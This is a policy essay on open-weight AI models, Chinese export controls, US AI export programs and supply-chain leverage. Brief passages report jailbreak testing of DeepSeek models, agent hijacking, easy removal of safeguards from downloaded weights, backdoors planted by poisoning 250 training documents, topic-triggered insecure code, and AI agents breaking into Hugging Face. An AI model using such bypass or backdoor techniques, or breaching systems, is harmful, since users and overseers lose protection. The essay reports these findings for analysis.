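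Gaps in test scores are harder to compare over time than gaps in months. *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, by Rogin and Frankel, reports that in July Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests, and was three points behind the best closed American model. By late November the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to have been ten points worse than its predecessor. Some of the widening is real, since American companies had released much stronger models, but the size of the real change can't be worked out from these scores.

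The lag may grow. Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months if American developers stop Chinese ones from distilling their models, though Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation. The November rule on rented chips already appears to be causing delays. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and a source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year.

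In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocks on distillation and limits on rented compute to take effect at different times. Blocking distillation mostly hurts post-training, the stage in which developers refine a finished model, so it slows minor updates first. Limits on rented compute mostly hurt pretraining, the much larger run that creates a new flagship model. A US rule meant to hold back China could therefore also delay free models that people in Brazil and Kenya would have downloaded.

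### How many people use Chinese open weights

The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that routes developers' requests to the models they choose and counts the tokens each model handles. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. Chinese AI developers as a group had more than 45% by April 2026 and close to 60% by August. According to a congressional report that Uren describes, 60% of requests from the United States that August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

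OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most users. A bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in the figures, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. A company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers doesn't appear either, which makes Chinese models look less popular. The congressional report warns only about the second omission, saying that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese open weights. Nobody seems to have measured which omission is larger.

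A share of tokens also differs greatly from a share of spending. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If Chinese models handled 60% of tokens and every other token cost 30 times as much, Chinese models would account for about 5% of spending. If the other tokens cost only five times as much, the Chinese share would be about 23%.

Downloads are a second measure. On Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. Users had also made 151,448 modified versions of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as of all Meta's models. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) write in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that American companies once had well over half of open-weight downloads, and that hobbyists and small groups who compress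 and repackage other people's models now account for many of the downloads. Download counts are a better measure of what developers try than of what the public uses, because an automated test may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a single download can serve millions of customers.

The measures at least show the same trend. Chinese developers have gone from a minor position to the largest share of open-weight use in about two years, and permissive licensing has probably helped. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases carry one of two standard licences that permit almost any use, compared with 29% of American releases.

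### The case for publishing

When a model's weights are published, no supplier can block particular uses of it. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff asked frontier models for help in analysing the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. No government had ordered a cutoff, and OpenAI and the other developers had good reasons for their safeguards, but Hugging Face still needed a model that it could use without a supplier's permission.

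Publishing also wins users, who give the model's maker influence over standards. Developers who adapt a model also write tools for it, train staff on it and publish fixes that its maker can use. Rogin and Frankel describe the worry in Washington that if the world builds on Chinese models, Beijing will influence technical standards, safety rules and even the political assumptions in software that hospitals and banks use for decades. This influence is limited because a developer on OpenRouter can switch models fairly easily, and someone who has downloaded Qwen can retrain it to drop some of its politics. Users are more locked in where a free model brings other products with it, such as a Chinese cloud service or Huawei chips.

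American politicians and companies mostly agree that the country needs strong open models, and argue about what to do until it has them. In July 2026, the White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). This would in effect have cut off American users. More than 20 companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and by August more than 200 organisations had signed. OpenAI and Google are on the list, and Anthropic is not. Many signatories stand to gain: Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents them out. (OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, since the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything.)

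The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that if most of the economy depends on a few closed models, each is a "single point of failure" that someone can breach, misuse or shut down. The events of June support their point about shutdowns. The signatories also ask policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use to improve their own models, from unlawful copying of closed ones.

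The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, proposes giving American AI companies the antitrust safe harbour they want, a law that would let them cooperate against theft and distillation without being sued for collusion. In return, any company that used it would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule matters because American open releases have been occasional, and a business can't plan around a model that may never have a successor. The institute admits that the target is narrow, since the models must be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to their makers' intellectual property.

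The two parts of this bargain partly conflict. The companies would cooperate to stop Chinese developers from learning from American models, then publish American models that those developers could study. This is tolerable as long as Chinese open models are about as good, because an American release then adds little to what anyone can already download. If the crackdown on distillation works and Chinese models fall further behind, the American releases would become the best free models in the world, available to rivals and criminals as well as customers, and the independent evaluators would have a much harder decision to make.

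### What published weights give an attacker

A developer that serves a model through an API can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. It loses all of these protections when it publishes the weights. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards with minimal effort, as CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* notes. Public inspection tends to make ordinary open-source software safer for everyone. Outsiders can also find and fix flaws in a published model, but someone who misuses the model has no reason to install the fix.

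Many Chinese models can be misused with little tampering. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, tried common tricks for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely, on average, to let an outsider hijack them. But publishing a model's weights doesn't inevitably mean weak defences, since OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Good defences protect an honest company from having its agent hijacked, but they do much less against a criminal who has the weights and can retrain the model.

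There is some evidence of actual harm. According to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. States benefit too. An August 2026 article in Just Security objects that the Chinese military is adopting these models, and it could use a published American model in the same way.

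Users of a foreign model also take a risk because they cannot check how its maker trained it. Research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese model contains a backdoor planted on the state's orders. But CrowdStrike found that mentioning Tibet or the Uyghurs made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws, even when the topic was irrelevant to the task. This could be a side effect of political training rather than sabotage. DoorDash, an American delivery company, told the congressional investigators that it treats everything its Chinese models produce as untrusted, which Uren considers sensible with any model.

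### The vulnerable world and adaptation buffers

Whether these harms are a reason to stop publishing depends on how bad they could get. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most pessimistic possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn useful balls and some that are dangerous but manageable. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion with sand and a microwave oven, nobody could have undone the discovery, and governments could hardly have kept people from getting the materials.

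Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation almost certain, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

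A hypothetical example shows why the number of users matters so much. If one person in a million would use a catastrophic weapon, and each person decides independently, the chance that at least one of 10,000 people with access will use it is about 1%. With 10 million people, it is over 99.99%. Vetting partners limits the number of people with access and screens out some of the most dangerous ones, while publishing the weights gives up both protections. The argument applies even if the model is not itself a black ball, as long as it could teach someone to make one.

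Bostrom's remedies include far more effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everybody, and much stronger global governance. These are hard to accept for anyone who worries about domination, and Bostrom recognises that such powers could serve a tyranny. So the vulnerable world hypothesis supports restricting dangerous weights, but taken to its conclusion it also supports a concentration of power greater than any AI company has now.

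Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a less drastic response in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner expects dangerous abilities to spread whatever governments do, because the cost of building a model with a given ability keeps falling. To prevent the spread, a government would have to control more and more computers and people. But the most advanced developers have each ability first, at great expense, and others follow later. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer and proposes using it to build defences.

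On this view, defenders must fix their software before open models catch up with closed ones. If open models are four to seven months behind on hacking, as the British institute estimates, defenders have about that long after a closed model gains a new hacking skill before anyone can download an open model that has it. That is enough time for a company with good engineers to repair its own code, but not for volunteer maintainers, who had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported.

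The approach depends on a defence being possible within the buffer. It suits software, which people can patch. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, because a new vaccine or better ventilation in public buildings may take years. Six months' notice would then be useless unless governments had started work long before. Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, said in November that models would soon be capable enough in biology and hacking to do actual harm.

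Several proposals combine openness with restriction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiered release, in which a developer publishes as much as a rigorous risk assessment supports and society prepares for the rest. This fits Toner's argument well, since a developer could hold back one generation of weights until defenders were ready. Tiered release also requires someone to judge the risk correctly, because a developer can correct excessive caution by publishing later but cannot undo a release.

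### Why China publishes

China's support for open weights is partly a response to its shortage of chips. When an American company runs Moonshot's Kimi model on its own machines, Moonshot doesn't need chips to serve that customer. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open models also give Chinese chipmakers something to design for. Open models build trust in companies that foreigners might otherwise avoid, because customers can run the model where its maker can't see their data.

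On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3, President Xi Jinping urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their best models, perhaps by barring publication, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). As Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing faces the same problem as Washington, because any model it publishes for friends is also available to its enemies and to criminals at home.

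By August, Cheung and Wang thought Beijing was settling on a tiered system. Developers would publish basic models freely, the government would review frontier models before release, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

### The October 2026 draft controls

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control list. Of the AI items, 6 would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence. A model would need a licence if it met any one of these conditions:

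- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the American rule of 2025 also used. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that, according to ChinaTalk (2026), which cites Epoch AI.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and DeepSeek's next model may well do so.
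- It ranks in the world's top ten on overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. The draft does not name a ranking body, and the rankings often disagree.
- Its developer trained it on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly as information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked.

The conditions on size, training and rank cover source code, architecture designs and training methods as well as weights. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) treats the data condition as separate, so a small model could need a licence because of its data alone. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) implied instead that a model had to be both very large and trained on important data. The data condition has two exceptions. One applies if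 important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several safety conditions, and the other applies if the data is lawfully public.

The bans cover models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. They also cover AI for writing and altering malicious code or for attacking critical infrastructure, military and government systems. AI that helps find software flaws would need a licence, since defenders use it too.

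How a model leaves China matters as much as what it can do. The table follows the Commerce Ministry's published answers on models that would need a licence:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, an app or a website | No licence |
| A lightweight version on their own device | No licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
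| The developer installs it in its own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

Weights that are already public would be exempt. The ministry promised that companies would get automatic licences almost as soon as they applied, and that members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July, would get extra help.

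The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the purpose of China's draft export order is leverage. Publishing a frontier model would require the state's permission, which Beijing promises to give but could later refuse. API access, which keeps foreign customers dependent on a Chinese company, would need no permission. The draft also covers chip designs and large computing clusters, which are hard to explain as a defence against hackers. This reading is persuasive about the powers Beijing would gain, but it is less certain that Beijing intends to use them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that observers have predicted a forced end to Chinese openness ever since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet the releases have kept coming.

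### After the draft

One part took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a register in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing wants the data before it decides what to license. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences, according to a Chinese state media account in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The state had an interest in publicising this, but the account suggests that officials were not using the register to block publication.

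Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December. Companies have become more careful anyway. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen without the weights. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If removing these abilities works, it lengthens the adaptation buffer, because teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than removing its refusals.

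The draft may not be the main reason for Alibaba's decision. The company had signalled a more closed approach months earlier, and a developer with a strong model can earn more by selling access than by giving it away. But in July Alibaba said it would publish Qwen3.8-Max, so its plans have changed more than once.

### Whether free releases make a country independent

Published weights protect a country from a sudden cutoff but leave it dependent on others for progress. Suppose a ministry runs the best open model, which is six months behind the frontier, and every foreign developer stops publishing weights. The ministry can keep using its model, whereas one that relied on an API would lose access the day its supplier withdrew. After a year, though, the ministry will be about eighteen months behind if the frontier keeps moving at the same pace and it cannot improve the model itself. A gap that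 size hardly matters for translating documents, but it matters a great deal for defending a network against people with newer models.

The October draft made this dependence more obvious. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, Vivek Chilukuri treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights, with consequences for other countries' AI sovereignty. Countries that adopted Chinese models to avoid an American veto could find that Beijing also has a veto, at least over the next release.

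American companies, like China, may stop supplying open models. They provided nearly two-thirds of the base models that government-backed projects outside the United States and China had disclosed by January 2026, with Meta's Llama used most, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Meta has since said that its newer Muse Spark model is not suitable for publishing in its current form, after tests put its chemical and biological abilities in the company's high-risk range. A developer can therefore end a country's supply for good safety reasons, without any government involvement.

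An essay in Lawfare compares free model weights to the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries. That equipment worked only as part of a larger system, and Ethiopia needed years and a second supplier, also Chinese, to regain some bargaining power. The comparison fits a country that runs Qwen on a Chinese cloud with Chinese engineers, but it fits poorly if the country runs Qwen on its own machines, because the weights also work on American chips and a local team can replace them with another model.

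Much therefore depends on what a country has besides the weights. It can refuse a supplier's terms for a year or two while it looks for another supplier if it has its own chips, engineers who can retrain a model, and tested copies of models from several developers. Otherwise, it relies on whoever hosts the model.

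## Exporting American and Chinese AI systems to other countries

The United States and China each want their own companies to supply the AI systems that other countries use. A company that sells a complete system instead of publishing a model keeps control of what the buyer will need next, such as newer chips, the cloud service or a better model. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, gives three American motives: lasting revenue, less room for Chinese exports later, and improvements to American hardware and software from wide use. Leicht thinks these motives also protect buyers somewhat, because a country that received a useless system could still turn to China. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) is more open about control. It argues that if American companies supply the world's AI infrastructure, Washington will see more of what others are developing and will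 have a means of denying adversaries access.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites consortia of companies to offer foreign buyers "full-stack" AI packages, which the US government then promotes. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires every package to include hardware and cloud services, systems for preparing and labelling data, models, security, and applications for a field such as healthcare or farming. Energy, the bottom layer in most descriptions of the AI stack, is optional.

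The rules about nationality are strict in some places and loose in others:

- The company that leads a consortium must have its main office in the United States and no foreign parent.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.
- American content should make up at least 51% of the hardware's value. This may be hard to reach when a Taiwanese company makes almost all leading AI chips, and the department can approve a package that falls short.
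- Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind the model. An open-weight model from, say, France can still qualify if an American company adapts and supports it, but a Chinese one cannot.
- In exceptional cases a foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the model, but only for its home market. An Indian developer's model could go into a package for India but not into one for Indonesia.

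American diplomats show foreign governments a menu of the packages the department has approved. Sellers of these packages may get introductions, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. Approval does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a buyer.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department approved the first 33 packages, from consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*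 (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which American agencies now write in place of "AI" because of an executive order.) Apparently no sales under the program had been announced by early December.

In June, *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warned that the program could become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The worry is reasonable, since Salesforce leads one of the 33 consortia and its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The call for proposals favours markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology, but the department uses no fixed scoring formula, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it applied that preference.

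The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* points out that many developing countries don't need a package on the scale of a data centre and may not yet know what they want from AI. It recommends smaller packages for them. For countries that are not close allies, it favours cloud services run by American companies, partly because these are more secure than hardware sales and harder for customers to leave.

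### Pax Silica

Pax Silica deals with the supplies that go into AI systems, rather than the finished systems that the exports program sells. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to make the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, less dependent on China. The first countries to sign its declaration with the United States were Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India followed in early 2026, and all nine signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains in November.

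Members say they will work together on investment, protect sensitive technology and reduce dependencies that another state could exploit. The declaration is not a treaty, and it does not guarantee any member a quantity of chips or access to any model. In August 2026 the State Department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports the effort but calls for more funding, more incentives to take part and stronger security guarantees, both for this effort and for the exports program.

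Singapore and Israel had been members from the start, but membership has not protected them from American export rules. The November rule on rented chips, which took effect four days after the San Francisco Declaration, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore unless the buyer is American. It also made it harder for some foreign designers of advanced chips to have them manufactured. Designers based in Israel face immediate disruption unless they already have American approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

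### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf states have the largest export arrangements so far. Most of the UAE's arrangements go through G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used to have close ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes its shift to American partners. In April 2024, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat. The two companies signed a binding agreement, with input from the American and UAE governments, to keep Chinese customers out and comply with American export law. A joint committee checks compliance, and disputes go to arbitration in London. G42 also removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies.

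The plans became much bigger in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. G42 would pay for and build a 10-square-mile campus that could eventually draw five gigawatts of power. OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies would run much of the computing there. Reports at the time said the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. In return, the UAE promised to fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

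What Washington has actually authorised is easier to see in a table.

| Authorisation | Local companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain | Not covered |
| UAE, July 2026 | No licence needed for G42 and its unit Core42 until 6 April 2027 | No licence needed for eight named companies |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Up to 100,000 chips through 2028 for QAI, the national AI company | Up to 200,000 chips through 2028 |

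The first row comes from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Emirati ambassador said in Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) that the UAE's first chips under the partnership had arrived by 8 May 2026, six months after that approval, and that the campus's first 200 megawatts were due to start "very soon". The ambassador also said the UAE was "not hedging".

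*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) sets out Qatar's terms, including checks on customers and on physical and remote access, which the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor. The announcement doesn't specify which chips Qatar will get. If they are as powerful as Nvidia's B300, 300,000 of them would have the computing power of about a million H100s, or about twenty times the national cap that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have set for ordinary buyers in Qatar or Poland.

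The July change for the UAE was the most generous. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of the groups that face extra missile and chemical-weapons controls and let its government agencies receive advanced chips without a licence. The eight American companies on the approved list are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state has this status, not even Israel.

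But G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless it has become a US company by then or has successfully reapplied. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become American, with mostly American investors. If it does, every company on the UAE's licence-free list will be American. The UAE would still have the buildings, the electricity and its government's own chips, but the company it built to lead in AI would answer to the US government.

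The same report says that the UAE earned its new status partly by fighting beside the United States, carrying out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepting hundreds of missiles. Critics suspect that money also played a part. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and Trump has reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company's executives. Although none of this proves that the payment led to the rule, it does mean that another country cannot easily tell how to get the same treatment.

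The chips may not be safe in the UAE. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that being a good partner against Iran does not show that the country can keep a data centre secure. Iranian strikes have knocked out two of the three data centres in Amazon's UAE region.

### What China offers

China offers other countries AI models that are free to download or cheap to rent. Its state banks have also lent money for digital infrastructure for years, which helps countries that need the buildings and machines too. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment, and its president ordered the government to move its data there from servers abroad. A ministry with little capital may find cheap models and loans more useful than a better chip it can't afford.

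Hardware is the weak part of China's AI exports, because Huawei has no chips to spare for deliveries as large as Qatar's. Buyers also have to consider how Washington will react. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use DeepSeek's models and 3,000 Huawei servers, and the minister's office withdrew the remarks a day later.

China has also launched an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely home, and it was launched a year later. Beijing says it will give developing countries help with AI and a say in the rules for AI, which few of them have in American-led groups such as Pax Silica. Beijing has also promised members extra help with export licences. This is a small benefit for now, but it shows that China, too, can reward friendly countries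 with access.

### What each supplier asks in return

Most obviously, the United States demands that buyers exclude China. Chavez expected the Gulf licences to forbid Chinese technology and staff and to require activity logs and American inspection rights. Rich buyers also invest in the United States in return, and the UAE's example suggests that military help also works in a buyer's favour.

China usually attaches fewer written conditions than the United States, but its Export-Import Bank has long required borrowers to spend at least half of a concessional loan on Chinese goods and services, close to the 51% American content that Washington seeks in its export packages. The larger burden comes later, when the country must repay the loan and needs the same supplier for repairs and upgrades. Chinese law also obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese cloud provider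 can keep a promise of privacy only if the government chooses not to demand the data.

Chinese terms suit a government that wants to avoid taking sides. The United States offers better chips and models to governments willing to drop Chinese suppliers, as the UAE was. For a country whose telephone network already runs on Huawei equipment, meeting that condition could cost more than the AI system itself.

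### Weaponised interdependence

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why both governments care so much about being the supplier. They argue that global networks are lopsided because new users join the hub with the most connections. Each new user makes the hub more useful to the next, until it is hard to avoid. A state with authority over such a hub can watch what others are doing, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Many earlier thinkers had instead expected trade to restrain states, since each side would lose from a break.

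Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to get paid for its oil.

Besides market share, the state needs legal power over the hub and officials who can use that power. The US government was still acquiring this power over AI in 2026, when it extended export law to cover API access in June and rented chips in November.

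Different parts of the AI stack give a supplier's government different amounts of power:

| What the buyer uses | What the supplier's government could learn | What it could cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the buyer's own data centre | Who bought them and, under the November rule, who the data centre's customers are | Future chips and spare parts |
| Rented cloud computing | Who is computing and how much, and sometimes the data | The whole service, at once |
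| A closed model through an API | The requests and the answers | The model, at once |
| An open-weight model on the buyer's own machines | Very little | Later versions |

Chips are the most effective chokepoint because buyers have few alternatives, but it used to be hard to tell who was using a chip once it was installed in someone else's building. The November rule changes this by requiring customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it may downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion. The United States can therefore use its power to refuse future chips to find out who is using the ones already sold.

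Cloud services give both kinds of power. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets US authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad, so keeping data in Abu Dhabi or São Paulo doesn't put it out of their reach if Microsoft or Amazon runs the data centre. Closed models also give both kinds of power, but they are the weakest of the three hubs. A customer that loses access to one can switch within days to a rival model that is only months behind, provided it can rent the chips.

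An export drive can therefore spread AI use to a hundred countries without spreading much power. If they all rent AI from the same few companies, the government with jurisdiction over those companies can monitor or cut off more people than before.

### How customers and suppliers push back

Farrell and Newman expected states to look for ways around any hub that someone had used against them. Buyers can react even if they were not the target. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sudden loss of service would cost a ministry $50 million and a backup system costs $2 million a year. The backup is worth buying if the ministry thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 4% a year. A ministry that had put the chance at 1% would not buy it, but would if the June cutoff of Anthropic's models raised its estimate to 10%. Every other ministry that drew the same lesson would do the same, so customers everywhere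 could react to Washington's dispute with one American company.

Even before the June order, Chavez (2026) warned in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, published in February, that Washington was offering AI sovereignty on its own terms while many countries were trying to depend less on the United States. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues that the order then undermined the administration's own export strategy. This may overstate the damage, since the UAE accepted better terms in July and Qatar signed in November, both knowing about the order. For now, demand for American chips is strong enough to outweigh considerable mistrust, though customers who want only a model can leave more easily.

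Suppliers of scarce inputs can also gain leverage by restricting exports. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, weapons and electronics. In May the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Neither country could quickly replace what the other supplied, and the United States lifted its restriction about six weeks later, in July, under a deal in which China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports.

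The Gulf states' assets are money, energy, land and, in the UAE's case, an air force. These helped them gain access but give them less power to retaliate, since the United States has other investors and many other places to build. The UAE's investment in American data centres weakens its position in a dispute because those buildings are subject to American law. The chips in Abu Dhabi give it more security. American companies could stop running the software and the US government could stop further shipments, but neither could easily remove the machines if the UAE refused to give them up.

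### The CNAS proposal, and what a promise is worth

CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, suggests how to make the American offer acceptable to countries with these worries. The administration had argued that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, which in practice means American technology. Scanlon and Chilukuri think few governments will accept that definition, and propose that the exports program make four commitments.

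On security, they recommend confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even during processing, so the cloud provider cannot read it. At least two American providers already sell this in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. It costs more than ordinary cloud computing, and they recommend that the program help pay the difference for health, finance and defence.

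Scanlon and Chilukuri argue that keeping all of a country's data at home is dangerous. In 2021 a fire at a French company's data centre in Strasbourg destroyed the data of thousands of customers who had no copy elsewhere. When Iran hit Amazon's data centres in the UAE, local rules requiring data to stay in the country limited the use of backups abroad. Scanlon and Chilukuri say governments should judge sovereignty by whether services keep running in a crisis.

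The United States can make its AI exports more open by including American open-weight models, after testing them for dangerous abilities. It can encourage partnership by favouring consortia with serious local partners. In Honduras, for example, the Californian company MeetKai works through the state telephone company, Hondutel.

These are sensible improvements, but they deal with surveillance and accidents better than with a deliberate cutoff. Confidential computing stops a provider from reading a ministry's data, but the provider can still turn off the machine. A backup in an American company's data centre in Germany helps after a missile strike, but not if the US government orders the company to stop serving the country. Only the open-weight models would keep working after such an order, and only on hardware that the country controls. Scanlon and Chilukuri wrote two months before the June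 order that fears of American "kill switches" may be overblown, and they propose no guarantee against a cutoff.

A contract can't guarantee uninterrupted service, because a company can't lawfully provide it if its government forbids the export, and most such contracts excuse the company in that case. American regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. The rule that favoured the UAE took effect in July with no public comment or waiting period, because export rules are exempt from both requirements, and the bureau could reverse it just as fast. The Microsoft–G42 agreement includes penalties and an arbitrator, but its purpose is to hold G42 to American security terms, and it doesn't bind the US government.

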